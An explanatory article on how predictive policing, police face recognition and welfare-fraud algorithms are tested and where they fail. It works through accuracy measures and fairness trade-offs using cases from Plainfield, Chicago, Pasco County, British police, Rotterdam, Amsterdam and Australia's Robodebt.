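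Real forecasts did fall unevenly across neighbourhoods. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the neighbourhoods PredPol recommended for patrols had three times the city's average Latino population, according to *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by the technology news site The Markup. But a feedback loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts and record more crime as a result, and there is little evidence that this happened. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) reports that in 11 departments with arrest data, arrests in the flagged areas were about as frequent on days without a forecast as on days with one.

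### What counts as a hit

When a system flags a place rather than a person, someone has to decide how large an area and how long a shift the prediction covers. A burglary across the street from that area, or ten minutes after the shift ends, counts as a miss. Larger areas and longer shifts produce more hits but give officers less useful directions.

Patrols can also distort the measured accuracy of forecasts, lowering it for crimes that they deter and raising it for crimes that only officers discover. If officers visit a box and no burglary follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the officers may have scared the burglar away. If they find drugs there, the forecast looks correct, but they might have found drugs on many other streets.

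The Markup avoided this problem in Plainfield, New Jersey, because police there had bought the software but hardly used it. Of 23,760 forecasts between February and December 2018, only 129 coincided with a police visit, and the reporters left those out. They counted a hit when a crime of the right type took place inside the box during the shift. Of 5,722 forecasts of robbery or aggravated assault, 32 were hits, a PPV of 0.6%. For burglary, the PPV was 0.1%. The forecasts predicted 34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types the software covered, a sensitivity of 10%. When the reporters counted a reported crime of any type as a hit, the PPV rose to 18%.

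The software's forecasts of robbery and assault in Plainfield were roughly 11 times better than chance, so The Markup's conclusion that it did slightly better than throwing darts at a map is too harsh for those crimes. Plainfield covers about six square miles, or some 465 boxes of the size the reporters used, and had 139 of these crimes in 297 days. A randomly chosen box and 12-hour shift would have been a hit about 0.05% of the time. The software's burglary forecasts were only about twice as good as chance. Beating chance is a low standard, because crime is concentrated on a few streets that officers already know. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, which had dropped the software, wrote that many officers believed they could make similar predictions from experience.

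Mohler and colleagues used a better comparison. In the Southwest division of the Los Angeles police, they checked the software's boxes on 117 days when officers did not receive them, and a crime analyst's boxes on another 117 days. The software's boxes contained 4.7% of the burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, compared with 2.1% for the analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained 1.0%, and boxes based on a simple map of the previous week's crimes would have contained 2.9%. The software also did better than the analyst in two police districts in Kent, in southern England, with 9.8% compared with 6.8% in one district and 6.8% compared with 4.0% in the other.

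These figures are sensitivities, and they look much better than the PPVs from Plainfield. But the software flagged 40 boxes a day in Southwest, or 4,680 in all, and those boxes contained 46 crimes, so at most about 1% of them were hits. That is not far from the Plainfield result for robbery and assault. Software can outperform a trained analyst even when about 99 in 100 of the boxes it flags contain no crime. Such a high error rate does little harm when a box only guides a patrol that would have been driving around anyway, but a flagged box gives officers no reason to suspect the people inside it.

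### Whether the patrols reduced crime

Mohler and colleagues also ran a trial to test whether acting on the forecasts prevented crime. It covered 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions. Each day the analyst and the software both produced a map, and officers received one of the two at random. The maps looked alike, and the officers did not know there were two kinds.

On days with the software's map, every 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes per division each week, or 7.4%. On days with the analyst's map, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant. In Southwest, the software's sensitivity fell from 4.7% to 3.9% when officers had its map, which is consistent with patrols deterring some of the crimes it forecast.

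The evidence that the patrols reduced crime is weaker than the randomized design suggests. The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went there when they had time to spare, which they have more of on quiet days, so low crime may have led to more patrolling rather than the reverse. The difference between the two estimated effects is also smaller than its standard error, so the trial did not show that the software's patrols were more effective than the analyst's.

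A direct comparison of crime on software days and analyst days avoids the problem of spare time and shows almost no difference. The Foothill division had 346 crimes on 62 software days and 347 on 62 analyst days. North Hollywood had 8.7 crimes a day with the software and 8.9 with the analyst. The trial covered too few days to rule out a reduction of a few per cent. Two of the trial's authors had co-founded PredPol, and three more sat on the company's advisory board.

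*Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Hollywood and Saunders, 2014), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared police in Shreveport, Louisiana, who worked from forecasts of high-risk blocks with police who used ordinary maps of crime hot spots. Property crime fell no more where police used the forecasts than where they used the maps. The method may not work, but the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect, and some units did not carry out the plan as intended.

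### What happened to the people on Chicago's list

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old on the list, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. Lum and Isaac recount that McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police.

Saunders and colleagues, who also worked at RAND, followed the 426 people on the list for a year. Three of them were among the city's 405 homicide victims. That rate of 0.7% was 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record, which shows that the model did identify people at higher risk. But its PPV and sensitivity for predicting homicide victims were both below 1%. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. Part of that increase must come from the broader target, since far more people take part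 in shootings or survive them than die in them.

The researchers compared people on the list with people who had similar records and scores but whom the police had left off. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed. They were 50% more likely to have at least one recorded street contact with police, and 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although that second figure is based on nine people on the list and five in the comparison group. Homicides in the city fell by about four a month after the list was introduced, but the researchers found similar drops when they moved the start date back to months before the list existed.

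The police explained the extra arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. This may have helped them solve cases, but it makes arrests a poor test of the list. Flagging people gives the police a reason to investigate them, and if the investigation ends in an arrest, the flag looks correct. People who were equally involved in violence but not on the list would be less likely to be investigated and arrested.

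By 2018 the pilot had grown into a database of 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that everyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor traffic offence, received a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests received none. An arrest raised a person's score even if it ended in dropped charges or an acquittal. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so people who stayed out of trouble during that time kept the same scores.

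Officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people with scores were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought 95% were, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. From 2015 police wrote scores into arrest reports, where prosecutors could see them. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Police also used the scores to choose targets for raids, according to the Daily Herald. RAND had evaluated only the first version, and by the time it published the results, the department was using the fifth. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019.

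### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a simpler method, a points system based on fixed rules. According to a 2020 investigation by the Tampa Bay Times, people gained points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Analysts then chose whom to put on a list of likely offenders, and deputies went to their homes repeatedly without a warrant or evidence of a new crime. A former deputy said the orders were to make people's lives miserable "until they move or sue". Deputies visited one 15-year-old, whose only arrest was for stealing motorised bicycles, more than 20 times within a few months. They also fined families for minor breaches such as uncut grass.

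In December 2024 the sheriff's office settled with four residents who had sued, and admitted that it had violated their constitutional rights. The office had credited the programme with a fall in property crime, but the newspaper found similar falls in neighbouring areas that had no such list.

A system like this can keep a person on its list almost indefinitely. Frequent visits give deputies more chances to notice an offence or provoke an argument. An arrest adds points, which are then used to justify more visits. This is the same loop as in the two districts, except that victims' reports do little to weaken it because the deputies produce so much of the record themselves.

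### After PredPol

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, best known for its gunshot detectors, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts about places.

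British police use both kinds. In *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, Amnesty International reported that almost three-quarters of UK forces had used predictive tools, mostly to forecast where crime would happen. It argued that the tools learn from records of discriminatory policing, including stop and search, and so send officers back to Black and poor neighbourhoods. It called for a ban. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that forces have limited resources and the public would expect them to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime. This is a reasonable defence of forecasting burglary, but it does not answer Amnesty's point about stop and search, because officers create those records by deciding whom to stop.

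The British government is extending both approaches. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch revealed that the Ministry of Justice was working on a model to identify people at risk of committing murder. The ministry said the project was for research only. In August 2025 the government announced £4 million towards an AI crime map of England and Wales, which it wants running by 2030. The map is meant to combine data from police, councils and social services to forecast offences including knife crime and antisocial behaviour. Residents report much of the antisocial behaviour in police records, but the police find many of the knives by searching people.

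## Testing accuracy before people are investigated

Testers can know the correct answer to a face search for certain, which they can't for a crime forecast, and investigators can usually establish whether a benefits application contained errors. Agencies can therefore measure how often these systems are wrong before relying on them. A sensible order is to start with cases with known answers, then use images or applications like those staff will handle. The agency can compare errors across groups of people, and finally run a small pilot that compares the system with its existing practice and with random selection.

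### A laboratory test on known faces

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and teenage police cadets. Some pictures imitated police custody photographs, and the rest came from phones and ordinary cameras. The gallery, the set of images to be searched, included about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, Black and white people.

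It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who had a photograph in the gallery, and the right person came first in 3,510 of them. It also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers whose photographs it had left out of the gallery, and measured the errors for both kinds of search at several thresholds. Sensitivity here is the share of searches for people in the gallery that return the right person.

| Threshold | FPIR | Sensitivity |
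|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.75 | 13.1% | 99.5% |
| 0.80 | 2.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The Home Office's figure of over 99% applies to the setting the police use, which neither the Home Office nor the National Police Chiefs' Council will disclose. In this test, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reached 99%, and at those thresholds the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was at least 2.7%. The published figure therefore shows that the system is good at finding suspects who are in the gallery, but not how often it produces false matches.

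A laboratory test is the fairest way to compare two products because both get the same photographs, but it predicts the number of errors in use poorly. The national gallery is about 100 times as large as the test gallery, and that difference alone would raise an FPIR of 2.7% to about 94%.

### Images from real cases

In the volunteers' photographs, the face was in focus and the eyes were open and about 200 pixels apart. Police searches start from images taken by security cameras, phones, dashcams and doorbells, in which the face is often turned away or partly covered.

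Police documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* hint at how much this matters. At the usual setting, 56% of searches returned a possible match. If real images behaved like the volunteers' photographs, nearly all searches of so large a gallery should have returned one, whether correct or not. The most likely explanation is that poor images score lower, for both correct and incorrect matches, although the software may also adjust its scores to the size of the gallery. If correct matches do score lower, the sensitivity in real cases must be below 99%.

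Even mild changes in image quality have large effects on accuracy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that the best software for matching one police mugshot with another missed about one person in 500 on that task, but about one in 30 when matching a kiosk photograph with a gallery of visa photographs. Most stills from shop cameras are far worse than kiosk photographs, and Pangelinan and colleagues found that heavy blur can reduce sensitivity to almost zero.

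Nobody has a large collection of poor-quality photographs with known identities on which to repeat the laboratory test. A police force could build a small one from solved cases in which fingerprints or DNA had identified the culprit. It would search with each original image twice, once with the culprit's custody photograph in the gallery and once without it, and count the misses and false matches. The results would probably still overstate the software's accuracy, because solved cases tend to have better evidence than unsolved ones, and any that a face search helped to solve are cases in which the software worked.

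### Comparing errors across groups

At a threshold of 0.8, Cognitec's software had an FPIR of 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. The rate was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Splitting the volunteers by both sex and ethnicity gives a different picture again:

| | FPIR at 0.8 | Sensitivity at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 90.5% |
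| Asian women | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 83.0% |

The 5.5% figure for Black volunteers is an average, and nearly all their false matches came from searches for women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches for everyone, but the software then missed 17% of the Black men who were in the gallery, compared with 1% of the Asian men.

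The test included 60 Black women, so their 9.9% rate of false matches has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The 0.04% rate for white volunteers is as small as its own standard error, as one would expect if a single person had produced all the false matches. The difference between the groups is much too large to be chance, but its size is uncertain. Newspaper claims that Black women have almost 100 times as many false matches as white women are more precise than the test allows.

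In a retrospective search, the person at risk of a false match is someone in the gallery who resembles the suspect and usually belongs to the same demographic group. The National Physical Laboratory calculated which groups the top-ranked candidates in false matches would belong to if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates, compared with about 1% of arrests. Asian men would make up 27%, compared with 7% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

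Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, they ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the order a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches with a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 reduced sensitivity by only seven points. Most of the lost leads may have been false, in which case the forces lost little, or the higher threshold may have rejected many correct matches because the images were poor. Police could not tell which without a test on real images. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, heard about the bias more than a year after the police did, and called this disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

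### The replacement software and the NIST results

The Home Office has bought new software from Idemia and planned to start trialling it in operation in early 2026. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats the test with the same volunteers. Idemia's software scores faces on a different scale. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong match was 3,051, so any threshold between the two gave no errors for any group.

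Outside that range, some differences reappeared. At a looser threshold, with an overall FPIR of 5%, the rate was 6.6% for Black volunteers and 3.5% for white volunteers, a gap that could be due to chance. At a much stricter threshold, the software found 98% of the Asian men in the gallery and 90% of the Black women. The software is still a great improvement on Cognitec's, whose false matches differed between Black and white volunteers by a factor of more than 100.

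A system can make no errors in a test and still have an error rate above zero. After 3,914 searches without a false match, the true FPIR could still be about 1 in 1,300, which would rise to roughly 8% in searches of the national gallery. Even this estimate assumes the searches were independent, but the same 401 people appeared repeatedly.

The US standards agency NIST tests far more people. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches with 858,098 photographs against a gallery of 727,975 border images, using country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. One algorithm's FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Another algorithm's FPIR for every group was at most three times its rate for East European women. NIST warns against applying these ratios to other galleries. The largest group in its gallery has nearly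 nine times as many people as the smallest, so it offers more chances of a false match.

False match rates differ between demographic groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes this to similar faces and, in some cases, to a shortage of training photographs of the group. Missed matches depend more on the photography. Bad lighting can hide the features of people with dark skin, and a camera at the wrong height distorts the faces of very tall or short people. Better photography would therefore help reduce missed matches, but would not remove the differences in false matches.

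IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reported in August that its latest algorithm ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. A month later, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported the sudden rise of a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories. Companies submit prototypes to NIST, so a police force should check that the version it is buying is the one that did well.

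### Whether group differences still matter

Defenders of face recognition can point to Idemia's results as evidence that the best software, at a strict setting, treats groups alike. They can also argue that ratios mislead when errors are rare. If software makes one mistake in a billion searches for one group and two in a billion for another, the second group's error rate is double the first's, but very few people in either group are harmed.

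The Federation of American Scientists accepts that point for unlocking phones but not for criminal investigations, where errors are common because the images are poor. It suspects that large ratios in good conditions predict large differences in bad ones. There is little evidence for this, again because suitable photographs are lacking. Estimates of the ratios also vary. Among the ten best algorithms in NIST's comparisons of pairs of photographs, false matches were on average 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, but the chief scientist of a leading company estimates that the ratio between races is about 1.5 in practice. Wrongly labelled photographs may inflate NIST's figures.

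In an earlier test, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. A disproportionate number of the 28 were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used the default confidence threshold of 80%, although it recommended 99% for police work in its documentation, and that the choice of mugshots might have skewed the result. The ACLU replied that such an inaccurate default was itself dangerous.

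Amazon was right that a test at one threshold doesn't describe the software at another, and this also applies to favorable results. British police used a stricter setting that greatly reduced the bias, but dropped it within weeks. Idemia's perfect score will protect people only if police keep the threshold in the range where the laboratory found no errors, and if thresholds in that range also produce no errors on images from real crimes.

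### Rotterdam's risk model and Amsterdam's Smart Check

Welfare models are harder to test than face searches. Testers can run a face search on volunteers whose identities they know, but the "right answer" for a benefits claim is usually an investigator's judgement, and investigators have examined only the claims that someone selected for investigation.

Rotterdam used a machine learning model to rank welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, a Dutch investigative organisation, analysed it with the magazine WIRED. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says that the model ranked people by clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. Seeming shy to a social worker also counted against a person, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). The city admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged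 vulnerable groups disproportionately, and has since stopped using it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that the city could have found the bias beforehand by examining the categories in the model. This is surely true for inputs such as clothing, and reading the list takes little effort.

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tested it much more thoroughly. Caseworkers there screen every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted software that would flag fewer people, and more accurately.

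Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a machine learning model whose workings staff can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, to give each application a score, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

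The city then ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants, which is a good way to find errors before they hurt anyone. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

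### Why fairness measures conflict

The first version of Smart Check was biased against foreigners by one measure but not by another. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives its results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Among people who did not need investigating, the model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But its flags were correct more often for non-Dtuch applicants (a PPV of 67%) than for Dutch applicants (60%). These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating.

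A difference in base rates makes this kind of conflict unavoidable. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, with 200 real cases in group A and 100 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B with A's error rates | Group B with A's PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| False flags | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 4.4% |
| PPV | 67% | 47% | 67% |

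If the software makes errors at the same rates in both groups, a flag on someone in group B is less likely to be correct, because there are fewer real cases to find. To give both groups a PPV of 67%, it must make only 40 false flags in group B. An innocent person in group A is then more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Rearranging the formula for PPV shows why:

false positive rate = sensitivity × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − PPV) ÷ PPV)

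If the software has the same sensitivity and PPV in both groups, its false positive rate must be higher in group A, because that rate is proportional to the odds set by the base rate, which are 1 to 4 in group A and 1 to 9 in group B. The exceptions are software that makes no false flags and software that finds no real cases.

A more accurate model can narrow both gaps at once, but no imperfect model can close them both. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to whack-a-mole, in which reducing one bias always increases another. The base rates may also be wrong. If caseworkers have been stricter with foreigners, the records will contain more "real cases" among them, and a model with equal PPVs on those records would reproduce that strictness.

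Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that was wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In the training data, it gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This nearly removed the gap between the two groups. But the difference in PPV grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, which the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still be unfair to smaller groups, such as migrant women.

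### Amsterdam's pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, and this time its flags could lead to real investigations. According to *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, an employee first checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. Internal tests had shown the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, but in the pilot it flagged more applications than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the ones that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

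The base rate probably explains the excess of flags. More than half of the past investigations in the training data were labelled as justified, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. If 7% of new applications needed investigating and the model's scores were otherwise accurate, an application that scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation, instead of 56%. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but it would not explain why the bias changed direction.

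Chance may have contributed to that. In a pilot of 800 men and 800 women, for example, a 22% difference could mean that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. A gap at least this large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. Pilots of this size can detect large biases, but they can't confirm or rule out moderate ones, especially in small groups.

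The comparison with caseworkers was also weak. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced their screening, so the city could not compare the two during the pilot, although the Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications. In a stronger design, the model, the caseworkers and a random draw would each select 300 applications from the same pool, and investigators would not know who or what had selected each one. Suppose they found problems in 120 of the model's selections, 105 of the caseworkers' and 30 of the random ones. The model would have found four times as many problems as the random draw, but its lead over the caseworkers could easily be luck. The random draw would also reveal cases the model missed. If the model had flagged only 12 of the 30 problem applications in the random draw, its sensitivity would be about 40%. However, 270 people with nothing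 wrong in their applications would be investigated because they were drawn at random, so the checks should be as light as possible.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. But the city could not say with confidence that the model did not discriminate, and in November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had told the city to drop the project, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers. The city had measured the caseworkers' bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it.

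## Deciding what a flag may trigger: Australia's Robodebt

In Amsterdam's pilot, a flag led an employee to look at an application again, and at worst to an investigation. Other agencies go much further. An agency can, in rising order of severity, look more closely at records it already holds, ask the person for information, suspend a payment, or impose a debt, a penalty or a criminal charge. Each step harms an innocent person more than the one before, so each needs stronger evidence.

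A step does more good than harm if

PPV > harm to an innocent person ÷ (harm to an innocent person + gain from a real case)

The table assumes that the agency gains A$2,500 by acting on a correct flag, about the average debt in the pilot of Australia's Robodebt scheme. The table's figures for harm are invented.

| Step | Harm if the flag is wrong | Minimum PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Closer look at existing records | A$25 | 1% |
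| Request for information | A$250 | 9% |
| Suspended payment | A$2,500 | 50% |
| Debt with a penalty | A$10,000 | 80% |

Even a PPV of 80% doesn't justify sending out debt notices if the agency could check the debts first. Suppose getting payroll records from an employer costs A$100 and settles whether the debt is real. For every 100 flags, the checks cost A$10,000 and prevent 20 false debts, which would have done A$200,000 of harm. On these figures, skipping the check makes sense only if the PPV is above 99%.

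A debt also needs an amount, which a flag doesn't supply. If someone owes A$300 and receives a bill for A$2,200, the flag is correct but the bill is A$1,900 too high.

Robodebt turned a discrepancy between two records into a debt, often without an official checking it first. It used a simple rule and no machine learning.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually has only a total from each employer, with the dates of employment. Robodebt's software compared that total with the earnings the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights of the job, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and issued a demand for the difference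 between the new amount and what the person had been paid.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and lawfully claims benefits for the second half. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
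|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | None claimed | A$50 |

The software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. A 10% penalty brings her bill to A$6,435, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

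This happens only if the employer's dates cover the whole year. If the employer had reported that she left after six months, the software would have put all her earnings in the first half and found no debt. But employers did not have to give dates more precise than the financial year. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by Australia's acting ombudsman, describes a woman, Ms H, who left her job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. The tax data showed her working there all year, and she received a debt notice for A$5,874.53. Centrelink eventually reduced the debt to zero.

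Averaging can also err in the recipient's favour. Under the same simplified rules, someone who earns nothing one fortnight and A$200 the next should lose A$50 of benefit in the second. Averaging gives A$100 for both, which is within the allowance, so the software calculates no reduction. The large false debts arise when people move between full-time work and benefits. Students are especially at risk because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as Peter Whiteford, an expert for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

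The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, warned in its guidelines that averaging income over 12 months would give the wrong result for people who had worked only part of the year. The guidelines allowed averaging only after staff had tried "every possible means" of finding the actual income.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

Before Robodebt, data matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and officers investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get fortnightly pay records from the employer. Many discrepancies had innocent explanations that an officer could find, such as an employer's trading name that differed from its company name.

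Robodebt began with pilots and a manual version in 2015, and the online system went into full operation in September 2016. The department soon went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. It planned about 783,000 reviews for 2016–17. By the end of 2016, the online system had sent debt notices to 126,571 people.

The department achieved this by no longer asking employers for records. Recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left five or more years earlier. At the start of the scheme, the department's website told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. The first letters gave people 21 days to respond online and left out the compliance team's telephone number. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff omitted the number to force people to use the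 website.

Replying didn't always help. The website asked people to confirm their income for the year, and many did because the total was correct, not knowing that the software would then average it. One of them, a casual security guard, received a bill for A$3,777.43 that fell to zero once he supplied more detail.

The software treated a failure to reply as confirmation of the debt. Under Bayes' rule, silence is evidence of a debt only if people who owe money are more likely to stay silent than people who don't. The letters went to the last address on file, so someone who had moved since 2011 would miss theirs whether or not they owed anything. In the 2015 pilot, only about 40% of recipients got in touch, so the department could have expected to average the earnings of most people it wrote to. By late January 2017, it had averaged the earnings of 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system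 had processed.

The flags were probably also becoming less reliable, so the department was imposing a harsher consequence on weaker evidence. Officers had previously investigated the cases most likely to be overpayments, and Robodebt moved on to the rest. Glenn noted that these might include a greater share of discrepancies that were not debts.

There was even less evidence for the 10% penalty than for the debt. A debt can result from an honest mistake, but the penalty required a finding that the person had failed to report income properly and had no reasonable excuse. The software added it automatically when people didn't reply. The Royal Commission called for "correspondingly compelling evidence" before any such penalty.

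### Why the government thought it would work

The government had promised to reduce its debt, and expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, spoke of being a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. The department argued that it had used averaging since the early 1980s, and that anyone could avoid it by providing their fortnightly income.

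Officers were leaving some 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined because checking them by hand cost too much, and some of these were surely overpayments. In the 2015 pilot, 69.6% of reviews ended in a debt, but some of those debts may have been false because the pilot used averaged income. Few people appealed, but this is weak evidence that the debts were correct, because people who never saw the letter or could not follow the calculation were unlikely to appeal.

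Another flaw in the savings forecast was its assumption that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies concealed a similar number of debts. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most promising cases from each year, and those cases had probably yielded most of the money.

These arguments support writing to more people, but not treating an unanswered letter as proof of a debt. The department could have used software to find the discrepancies and write the letters, then asked employers for records before demanding money. It would have handled fewer cases and probably recovered less than the forecast, but the forecast included money that many people did not owe.

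### The warnings and the court cases

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 Morrison signed a document noting that the plan would need new legislation. Within two weeks, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no new legislation was needed. The proposal did not mention averaging, and it falsely claimed that the department would not change how it assessed income.

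By January 2017 there were many newspaper reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and reports of a young man's suicide. The ombudsman investigated, and Glenn's report in April 2017 criticised the confusing letters, the poor planning and the burden on people who could not get old records. Feedback from the ombudsman's office during the investigation had already led to improvements, such as sending letters by registered post and including a telephone number. But the report also described the debts as accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department, which is true of almost any calculation, however poor the information. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful. In a follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" and, after lobbying by the department, did not raise the question of legality.

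Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, were cancelling debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest. The tribunal didn't publish the rulings, which made them easier for the department to ignore. In August 2018 an outside law firm, Clayton Utz, advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging of this kind. Officials never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

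Two recipients then went to the Federal Court. The department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling in her case. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income. The government settled Deanna Amato's case in November 2019, and the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. That month the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

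### How many debts were wrong

Of the people who received a letter about a discrepancy, 20% explained it and never had a debt. In early 2017, critics said this meant that 20% of the debts were errors, which Glenn rejected. For a request for information, 20% is a good result, since about 80% of the letters might still have concerned a real overpayment. But the figure leaves out people who owed nothing and did not reply, so it is closer to a minimum for wrong flags than to an estimate of wrong debts.

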